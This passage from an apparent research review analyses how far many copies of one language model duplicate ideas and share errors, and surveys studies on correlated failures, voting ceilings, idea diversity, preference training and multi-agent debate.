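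For example, suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is 0.5 and its variance is 0.4² = 0.16, so ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The ceiling is 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A majority vote of 51 copies would get almost all the easy problems right and almost all the hard ones wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as one copy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples have a correlation (ρ) of zero by construction, but this holds only within one problem. Across problems, they measured correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 on two multiple-choice tests before the agents communicated. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated prediction markets in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten copies of one model were all right or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would be, and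 their N_eff was about 1.4.

The correlation depends on the test as well as the model. On a test with only the easy problems from the example, the same copies would have a ρ of zero, because every problem would be equally easy for them. A high ρ on a mixed test therefore doesn't prove that copies have unusual blind spots, since some problems are hard for everybody.

### Copies compared with different researchers

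Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models existed. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that the versions tend to fail together because different teams find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that work in different ways. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) applies both theories to programs written by language models.

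In the example with easy and hard problems, two copies of the model both fail on 1% of the easy problems and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. If the second researcher has the same average ability but finds an unrelated half of the problems hard, both fail on 25%. If the second researcher is good at exactly the problems that the first finds hard, both fail on 9%. Researchers with complementary strengths can therefore do better than the 25% that independent failures would give, which copies can never do.

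Real researchers probably share some difficulties, but fewer than copies do. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program for missile defence, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using various models and programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

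Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a single program, presumably because at least two programs in each group shared a bug.

These programs came from different models but still shared errors. The extra penalty for homogeneity is therefore the correlation among copies minus the correlation among the researchers they replace, which is smaller than the full correlation among copies.

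### How verification changes the result

A vote almost always fails on hard problems because most copies are wrong. But if a test such as an experiment or a proof checker can recognise a correct answer, only one copy has to find it. When each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. On the hard problems in the example, where p is 0.1, 50 attempts find a solution with probability 0.995.

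The expected number of different ideas a team of copies proposes is the sum, over all ideas, of the probability that at least one copy proposes the idea. The expected number of problems the team solves is the same sum taken over problems, using the probability that at least one copy solves each problem. In both cases, the result for a large team depends on the ideas or problems that any one copy is very unlikely to propose or solve.

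Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed data on repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all attempts failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average across problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems had tiny success rates. They proved that the exponent depends only on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, N attempts leave a fraction 1/(N+1) of the problems unsolved, or about 2% after 50 attempts. If more of the problems are very hard, it could take a hundred times as many attempts to cut the unsolved fraction by a factor of ten.

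A problem is a blind spot for any number of copies only if their success rate on it is zero. If copies solve a problem once in a million attempts, it is a blind spot for a team of a thousand, which has a 0.1% chance of solving it, but a team of three million has a 95% chance. Nobody could tell such a problem from an impossible one after a few thousand failures, so some apparent shared blind spots in small experiments might disappear in the enormous populations that forecasters imagine.

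Verification has three limits. The first is the computing power that tests require. At a success rate of 0.1, a company has to test ten ideas on average to find a good one, but at 0.001 it has to test a thousand. A thousand tests are feasible if each is a quick run of a program, but not if each is a large training run, because computing power for experiments is already scarce. More copies can propose more ideas, but they don't reduce the number of tests needed per success.

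Tests also make mistakes. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and a small experiment wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand ideas, about one good idea and ten bad ones would pass, and the company would need another way to tell them apart. If it asked its copies to vote, it would face the problem of shared errors again.

Finally, the test has to be independent of the copies. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an analysis of satellite records in which two methods of checking relied on the same file of definitions. Both therefore interpreted status codes the same way, even when the file was wrong. The researchers found the errors only by consulting the catalogue's documentation. Copies that review each other's work could have the same weakness, because a reviewer with the same weights may find the same bad argument convincing. *Consensus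 is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that extra samples help when an external check can filter them, but otherwise reinforce shared misconceptions.

### Three shapes of penalty

A homogeneity penalty could reduce the value of every copy by the same factor, lower the exponent λ, or cap total output. The effects of these three penalties are similar for some team sizes and enormously different for others. In the table, the first row assumes each copy is worth a quarter of an independent researcher, the second assumes λ is 0.5, and the third assumes there are 1,000 equally likely ideas to find. The two larger team sizes come from Forethought's example.

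| Shape | Effective output of 1,000 copies | Of 30,000 copies | Of 30 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount per copy | 250 | 7,500 | 7.5 million |
| Lower exponent | 32 | 173 | 5,477 |
| Ceiling | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Of the three penalty shapes, the ceiling looks the mildest at 1,000 copies but is the most severe at 30 million. A measurement at one team size can't distinguish them, and even several measurements may not reveal a ceiling that lies beyond the team sizes measured.

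The discount stays constant if the copies spread out as the team grows, so that the same fraction of their work overlaps. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) proved a result of this kind in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, for k identical searchers who can't communicate and are looking for a treasure in a long row of boxes. The searchers would find the treasure k times as fast as one searcher if they could divide the boxes between them, but no faster than one if they all opened the boxes in the same order.

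But each searcher can also choose at random. In the best method for k searchers, each one opens two random boxes from the first k+1, then two more from the first 2(k+1), and so on, never opening the same box twice. For a treasure far along the row, this is (k+1)²/(4k) times as fast as one searcher, or about k/4 for a large team. A thousand searchers are therefore about 250 times as fast as one, even though they are identical and don't communicate. The method works because every searcher knows the size of the team and looks further along the row when the team is larger. Copies that proposed whatever came to mind first would not adjust to the team's size in this way.

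The exponent is lower if the copies draw from a long list of increasingly rare ideas without adjusting to the size of the team. Output hits a ceiling if the list is finite or if no copy can solve the remaining problems.

Bertalanič and Fortuna show that the formula for N_eff can produce all three shapes, depending on how ρ changes as the team grows. If ρ stays the same, N_eff has a ceiling. If ρ falls in proportion to 1/√N, N_eff grows as √N, and if it falls in proportion to 1/N, each copy counts for a constant fraction of an independent one. For copies that answer separately, there is no reason for ρ to fall, because adding another copy doesn't change how the first two answer. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments on right and wrong answers, every fit gave a ceiling or something very close to one.

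### Why N_eff is not λ

N_eff describes many copies answering the same question, but most of a research staff works on different tasks, so a low N_eff doesn't mean that a million copies are worth only one or two researchers. Suppose 1,000 copies each try to fix a different bug, with a 50% chance of success. They will fix 500 on average, whatever the correlation between them, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on correlation. Counting the copies as 1.6 independent researchers would give an estimate of less than one bug fixed.

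Even independent researchers working on a single question would soon have nothing to add. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 similar ones on such questions. They also proved that no team can gain more information about an answer than the initial uncertainty about it. Some of the saturation in these experiments therefore comes from giving the agents only one question to answer, whereas research has many open questions and new results raise more.

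The effect also differs when a company keeps only the best of many proposals for the same problem. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation in innovation, where bad ideas do little harm because people can discard them. Suppose proposal quality follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ between any two copies. The best of N independent proposals is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. When proposals are correlated, this gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ) because they differ less in quality. For very large teams, N copies are therefore equivalent to about N^(1−ρ) independent researchers.

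A ρ of 0.64 would then imply a λ of about 0.36 rather than a ceiling. The approximation is rough for smaller teams. It makes 1,000 copies equivalent to 12 independent researchers, while a more exact calculation gives about 24. Either result is a heavy loss, but much less severe than the limit of 1.6 for a vote.

An AI company's work would include all of these situations. Copies could divide up the coding. They could also compete to design small experiments, because the company can test every proposal and keep the best. But when the company has to choose a direction for a training run it can afford only once, it relies on the copies' research taste, and asking a million of them may be little better than asking two.

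## How often do copies of one model propose the same idea?

The most direct way to measure duplication is to give one model the same request many times and count the different ideas. Each answer represents what one copy would propose working alone.

### Four thousand research proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research proposals on each of seven topics. All the topics concerned prompting, which means finding better ways to word requests to language models. To detect repeats, they used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above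 0.8, a threshold they chose after inspecting examples.

About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from one batch to the next, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off. If duplication were the only loss, 4,000^λ = 200 would give an average λ of about 0.64, close to Forethought's 0.6. But λ must have been much lower by the end, because the total levelled off.

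Copies working separately might repeat ideas even more often, since the prompt here listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. Half of the time, the prompt also included ten relevant papers, chosen at random from a list of 20 to add variety. However, the method may have counted some different ideas as duplicates. Every proposal followed the same outline, which covered the problem and existing methods as well as the new one, so two different solutions to one problem could look alike. False matches would also become more likely as the list of earlier ideas grew, which would flatten the curve even if the model kept producing new ideas.

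The repetition would not have been noticeable from reading single ideas. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from the AI gave its top-ranked ones an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for proposals by human researchers. There were only 49 human proposals, too few to measure duplication among people in the same way.

### Repetition in everyday requests

Models repeat themselves on ordinary requests too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from people's conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among those 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social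 media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same one.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast exaggerates the repetition. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. In the paper's reanalysis of the original answers, pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original analysis exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models did repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

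Fifteen newer models do no better on this measure, with an average similarity within a model of 0.805. Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared single answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The differences between companies' models shrank over time, most clearly when the task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects.

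Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time and had another model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river, while 23 other comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. This mix of one very common idea and many rare ones looks more like Zipf's law than a pool of equally likely ideas. However, most of the rare metaphors came from five models that often gave several in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

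People might be just as predictable, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Research ideas from newer models

A test on machine learning research is more relevant to copies of an AI researcher. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) condensed 16,068 papers on language models into 273 building blocks, such as a training method or a way of evaluating models. They gave the list to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for a novel but feasible combination of three blocks. Each model answered 300 times in separate calls, with the list in a new order each time. Each also produced 300 combinations in a single call, where it could see its earlier choices.

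| Source of the 300 combinations | Different combinations | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, separate calls | 190 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate calls | 234 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single call | 277 | 197.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 294 | 182.7 |
| Random choice | 300 | 250.4 |

In the middle column, two combinations are the same only if all three building blocks match. The effective number, known as the Vendi score, also accounts for partial overlap. It would be 300 if no two combinations shared a block, and 1 if all were identical.

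If all ideas were equally likely, Claude's 190 different combinations in 300 attempts would imply a pool of about 300, although the list allows more than 3.3 million. The same calculation gives about 580 for Gemini. The real pools are probably larger, because both models strongly favoured some choices and would have produced rarer combinations with more attempts. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks, appeared in 43% of Claude's combinations, compared with about 1% if it had chosen at random.

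The evidence on scientific hypotheses is harder to interpret. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the text of 102 papers from materials science and biology, and asked each model ten times for a new hypothesis that went beyond the paper. Ten hypotheses from one model had an effective number of 2.9 for the materials papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6 and 3.1.

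These numbers may overstate duplication because they come from embeddings, which score even different ideas as similar. Ten different hypotheses with a similarity of 0.70 to one another, which is typical of different ideas that answer one request, would have an effective number of only about 3.2. The ten hypotheses from each model may therefore have been mostly distinct. But different technical hypotheses might be less alike than different answers to everyday requests, in which case more of the ten were repeats.

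### Comparisons with people

In the product-idea experiment by Meincke and colleagues, ideas from a group of students had an average similarity of 0.243, compared with 0.415 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled five data sets from four studies, and the AI's ideas were less varied than people's in all five, though the gap ranged from small to very large. One data set compared 774 ideas from 42 Dutch students with 781 from GPT-3. All the AI ideas came from GPT-3 or GPT-4, which are now old models.

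Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found a similar gap on standard creativity tests. Answers varied much less across different models than across people, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in how people and models structure their answers.

The best human baseline for research ideas comes from Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and had them propose an idea. Another model sorted the papers' ideas and the models' ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

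Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The effective number of motivations, based on how the ideas were spread over the seven kinds, was about 6.1 for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models.

This comparison is not quite fair to the models. The human authors knew far more than a few abstracts, and journals and conferences reject papers that are too close to earlier work. The human ideas also came from people across whole fields, who probably think less alike than researchers at a single AI company. However, when Chen and colleagues gave two models summaries of the full papers, the models' ideas moved further from the human pattern.

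Two ideas of the same kind need not be duplicates either. Combining two methods of designing batteries is a different idea from combining two methods of translation. But a shared preference for one kind of idea leaves other kinds scarce. Two of the models did propose replacing an existing component, though in only 0.9% of cases, compared with 9.1% for people.

### Why models narrow their answers

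A language model first learns to predict text written by many people. Companies then train it further to give useful answers, often by having raters choose between pairs of answers and making the preferred kind more likely. This preference training could narrow a model's ideas if raters favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they do. When two answers were equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one that a model without preference training was more likely to produce. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, because the new ratings would share it.

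Researchers have tested this explanation by comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews one such test, by Liu. Answers stayed varied after fine-tuning on example answers but narrowed during preference training. After preference training, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test set. Some of that agreement is desirable because the questions are factual.

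*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that much of the loss happens before preference training. It compares two models trained from the same base, one to answer directly and one to reason first. The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning on answers written by other models, which left little for preference training to remove. The model that answered directly lost 38% at that stage and more during preference training. A third version skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It kept a median of 94% of the variety across 15 tasks. If companies trained AI researchers mainly this way, copies might repeat each other less than today's models do.

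Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models came out more varied than the data they were meant to match, and further fine-tuning brought their variety closer to the target. The particular training examples also matter. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model.

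Most of these causes come from choices that companies make during training, so the amount of duplication could change a lot from one model to the next. However, none of the tests that compared training stages measured research ideas.

### Temperature, wording and context

A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it is the simplest way to make copies differ, but very high values tend to produce nonsense. Jiang and colleagues doubled the usual temperature to 2 and used a filter called min-p to remove the least likely words. Nearly identical answers became less common, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. The extra randomness may have changed the wording more than the ideas. Min-p may also be a weak method, since Schaeffer and colleagues point out that tests with human judges did not show it to increase variety.

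Rewording the request helps somewhat more. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models in one version to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for design problems. Better instructions made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions remained similar to one another, with a strong bias towards digital technology.

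Longer reasoning can increase homogeneity. When Chen and colleagues turned on reasoning mode, the share of ideas that bridged separate lines of research rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning seems to have strengthened the models' existing tendencies.

Letting the model see its earlier choices had the largest effect of the changes tried on research ideas, raising Claude's effective number from 56.5 to 197.9 in the building-block experiment. But when Si and colleagues showed a model its earlier titles, 95% of its ideas were still duplicates. The building-block experiment used a newer model, which was probably better at following the instruction, and its 300 combinations are easier to keep apart than 4,000 proposals. The list of building blocks may also have helped by suggesting options the model would not have thought of. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*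 (2025), a GPT model inventing concepts for artworks reused concepts from its other runs 74% of the time when it could choose anything, but 59% when it chose from a list. Copies without such a list might therefore repeat each other more than the building-block experiment suggests.

### Copies with different tasks and histories

A company would not normally give thousands of copies the same request, and giving them different tasks removes much of the overlap. In the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, one model's hypotheses about the same materials paper had an average similarity of 0.72, while hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers had an effective number of 6.5, compared with 2.9 for ten about one paper.

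If 4,000 attempts on a topic yield at most 200 different ideas, seven prompting topics with 4,000 attempts each would yield up to 1,400, provided the topics did not overlap. Spending all 28,000 attempts on one topic would probably have added few ideas to the first 200. The number of different ideas would then depend more on how many separate problems the company can define than on how many copies it runs.

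Copies also build up different histories as they work, which could make them more or less alike. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an automated system that chose its next experiments based on earlier evidence. Its hypotheses were more varied than those from a standard search.

Artiles and colleagues saw the opposite when they put research ideas through an automated process that refined each one, ran experiments and wrote a report. Of the ten ideas from Claude's separate calls, two were about interpreting neural networks at the start and eight were by the final report. Gemini's count rose only from four to five. Ten ideas are a small sample, but all the ideas went through the same process, and those built from random combinations hardly drifted. Artiles and colleagues suggest that Claude's ideas were already close enough to this familiar subject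 for repeated refinement to move them into it.

Tests that give every copy the same prompt overstate duplication among copies that already have separate assignments. They are much more realistic when many copies with the same information must decide what to try next. The copies would all know the company's latest results and the same published research, and many would choose the same project unless the work were divided among them. Improving AI software is also a narrow field compared with the whole of science, so a preference that produces similar ideas across distant subjects could produce duplicates there.

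## How many independent judgements does a team of copies supply?

When a company can't test every idea, it must rely on its researchers' judgement about which ones to pursue. Several groups have measured how much extra copies improve a judgement by giving teams of copies questions with known answers and combining their replies. In most of these experiments, a large team of copies did hardly better than one.

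### A market of copies

Begin and colleagues simulated prediction markets in which the traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each question paired a true answer with a false one from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The copies took turns betting over three rounds, and each could see the current price, which rose for whichever answer attracted more money. Copies that bet well had more to spend on later questions, so the market should have given more weight to the best-informed copies.

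A single copy working alone chose the true answer 70.2% of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies did no better, scoring between 66.0% and 69.6%. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.64 to 0.68 in these markets, and about 0.70 in a larger set of markets that also included agents instructed to bet on the false answer. The effective number of independent judgements, N_eff, stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 at every team size.

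Copies that answered separately, with no market, had almost the same correlation, which suggests that the copies in the market were not simply following the price. The correlation without a market averaged 0.68 across four model families, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, and mixing Llama with Qwen raised N_eff from 1.4 to about 2.3.

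TruthfulQA is a harsh test for this purpose, because models learn from text in which people repeat the same misconceptions. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found similar results on five tests with no convenient way to check answers. Even with 25 times the compute needed for a single answer, polling did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Numerical estimates ought to suit a team better, since guesses that are too high can cancel guesses that are too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions. These questions ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1. They split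 each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder that varies from copy to copy, which is the only part that averaging removes.

In the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. Thirty copies therefore had an average error only 1.7% smaller than one copy's. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

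Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. But this tendency explained only 17% of the shared error in the median model. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to fit a correction, which removed the models' overall bias but left the rest of the shared error unchanged. Most of that error seems to be specific to each question, so a company could not remove it with a general adjustment.

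### Does preference training make copies err alike?

Preference training, which can narrow a model's ideas, may also make its copies' errors more alike. To test this, Begin and colleagues compared versions of models saved just before and just after this training. In Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. A pair of models from Princeton showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version did little better than guessing, which would keep its correlation low. A later stage of reinforcement learning in the smaller Tulu model added only 0.03.

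The two versions in each pair differ only in the preference training, so this is good evidence that the training raised the correlation. But a higher correlation need not mean that the copies have less knowledge between them. Suppose copies of a model choose the right answer 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.04. If training makes every copy always give its more common answer, all the copies will be right on the first half and wrong on the second, and the correlation will be 1. A company that takes a majority vote among very many copies would get the same answers before and after the training.

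However, a company that can check answers is much worse off after the training, because no number of attempts will produce the right answer to a question in the second half, whereas a few would have been enough before. Training that makes a model more consistent could therefore turn a question it often gets wrong into one that every copy always gets wrong. In the larger Tulu model, a single copy's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, and either greater consistency or better knowledge could explain the rise.

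Preference training may not have the same effect across different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained three small models to judge which of two answers people would prefer, and prompted each model in two styles, making six judges. The average correlation among the judges fell slightly after training, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training used only about 200 examples, and most pairs of judges were different models rather than copies, so the result is compatible with a large effect on copies.

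### How debate reduces variety

Copies can also discuss a question before giving a final answer. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mainly copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent first answered alone, then went through two rounds of seeing the others' answers and revising its own. The Ringelmann effect is a classic finding that each member of a human group contributes less as the group grows.

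To describe how variety changes with team size, they assumed that the correlation falls as the team grows, according to ρ = c·N^(−b). Putting this into the formula for N_eff gives

N_eff = N/(1 + c(N−1)N^(−b))

Here c sets how similar the copies are, and b sets how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. The value of b determines which of the three penalty shapes applies. N_eff cannot exceed 1/c if b is 0, grows roughly as N^b/c if b is between 0 and 1, and grows in proportion to team size if b is 1 or more.

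They fitted the formula to both the correctness and the variety of the answers. For variety, N_eff is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the team's. On word problems with numerical answers, copies that answered alone had a b of about 0.25, so variety kept growing. After debate, b was close to zero. Thirty debating copies had an N_eff of about 1.8, compared with about 6 for copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. On multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely from the start that N_eff stayed low with or without debate.

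The growth on word problems is less useful than it seems, because wrong numerical answers can differ without any copy being more likely to be right. Scattered errors do help when the copies vote, though. If only 20% of copies find the right number but the wrong answers all differ, the right number still gets the most votes.

Conformity explains why debate produces a ceiling. In a simple model, a copy in the minority adopts the majority's answer with a fixed probability a for each majority member whose answer it sees. If it sees k others in each of t rounds, disagreement shrinks to about (1−a)^(kt) of its initial level. This fraction doesn't depend on team size, so adding copies doesn't preserve the variety of answers. The experiments roughly confirmed that only the product of k and t matters. In teams of ten, seeing two others for six rounds and seeing four others for three rounds both led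 to agreement of 0.66 to 0.69 on the word problems.

Debate raised the copies' accuracy on the word problems by 16.4 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. But copies that only reconsidered their own answers gained 18.2 points, so the benefit seems to come from reconsidering rather than from anything the other copies contributed. On Fermi questions, debate reduced the spread of a team's answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. An observer might have wrongly taken this convergence as a sign of accuracy.

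Conformity can also do harm. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims, and how the models were connected did little to predict where the group ended up. Begin and colleagues found that nine truthful copies debating one that argued for the wrong answer scored 74.0%, slightly above a single copy's 70.2%. A team with one truthful copy and nine misleading ones scored 44.0%, worse than guessing.

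### Two different agents and sixteen alike

Yang and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of effective channels, meaning independent sources of information about the answer. Two agents that solve a problem by the same algebra count as one channel, but they count as two if one of them uses geometry instead. If each new channel has probability a of revealing a missing piece of evidence, K channels leave at most (1−a)^K of the original uncertainty. At a = 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of it and four leave at most 24%. A copy that repeats an existing channel does not reduce the uncertainty.

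They estimated the number of channels without knowing the right answers by comparing embeddings of the agents' reasoning, using essentially the same calculation as the Vendi score. On one science test, teams of copies had about 1.2 channels and answered 81.3% of questions correctly by vote. Teams that varied both the models and the personas in their prompts had about 1.5 channels and scored 87.5%.

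Across seven tests, two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7% by vote, compared with 65.3% for 16 copies. This result is less striking than it looks, because copies stopped improving after about four agents, so sixteen were little harder to beat than four. The score for copies is also an average over three models, and a mixed team may benefit from including a better model than the average one. But larger mixed teams did much better than two agents, peaking at 76.9%, while copies never exceeded 65.5%.

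Variety also helped in other comparisons, but the size of the benefit differed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a strong model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a group of different models chose among them. The group's choices beat a majority vote of the 12 on all seven tests, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. On the Fermi questions, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by only 6.6% compared with teams of copies, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat a team of copies of the best model.

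Variety may also expose a team's uncertainty without leading it to the right answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared teams chosen for variety with equally capable ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the varied teams gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer right answers, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

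The table compares the ceilings on N_eff for copies and for different models. The first two rows are based on errors, and the others on the variety of answers after debate in teams drawn equally from three model families.

| Test | Source | Ceiling for copies | Ceiling for different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Begin and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fermi questions | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 1.1 | 1.7 |
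| Hard exam questions | Bertalanič and Fortuna | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Word problems | Bertalanič and Fortuna | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | Bertalanič and Fortuna | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In each test, the ceiling is about 45–70% higher for different models than for copies, but different models are still far from independent. Most of what makes copies fail together also makes other language models fail on the same questions.

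### Do stronger models err more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared different models rather than copies. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In another set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for those similarities.

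Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models had a correlation of 0.20 and counted as 2.8 judges. Copies of one leading model are probably at least as alike as models from three different companies, so on this task any number of copies would probably count as fewer than 1.8 independent judges.

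Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend, because they account for a larger share of apparent errors when the models are more accurate. Suppose several judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of questions, and the key is wrong on 4%. When the key is wrong, a judge who answers correctly is marked wrong, and usually so are all the others. The judges' errors would then appear to have a correlation of about 0.40. For weaker judges who are wrong on 35% of questions, the same faulty key would produce a correlation of less than 0.02.

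A few bad labels can't explain all of the correlation, though. On a second set of questions, about which answer was safer, the three leading models agreed with the labels only 71% of the time and still had a correlation of 0.60. Some of that correlation could come from a shared opinion about safety that differs from the raters', which would still matter to a company that wants independent views.

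Average correlations can also hide the questions that every model misses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, so a few errors in the answer key would make a difference. But if the excess is real, teams share more blind spots than their N_eff suggests, and some of these extend across the whole industry, so a company could not remove them by adding another company's model.

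Results on copies of stronger models are scarcer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that moving from Qwen2.5-7B to the 32B version lowered the ceiling on answer variety from about 1.8 to 1.3 on word problems, and almost to 1 on the other two tests. Five copies of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had an N_eff of 1.02 after debate. But that model was right 87.2% of the time on its own, and copies that are always right also always agree, so low answer variety is partly a sign of success.

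### People as the comparison

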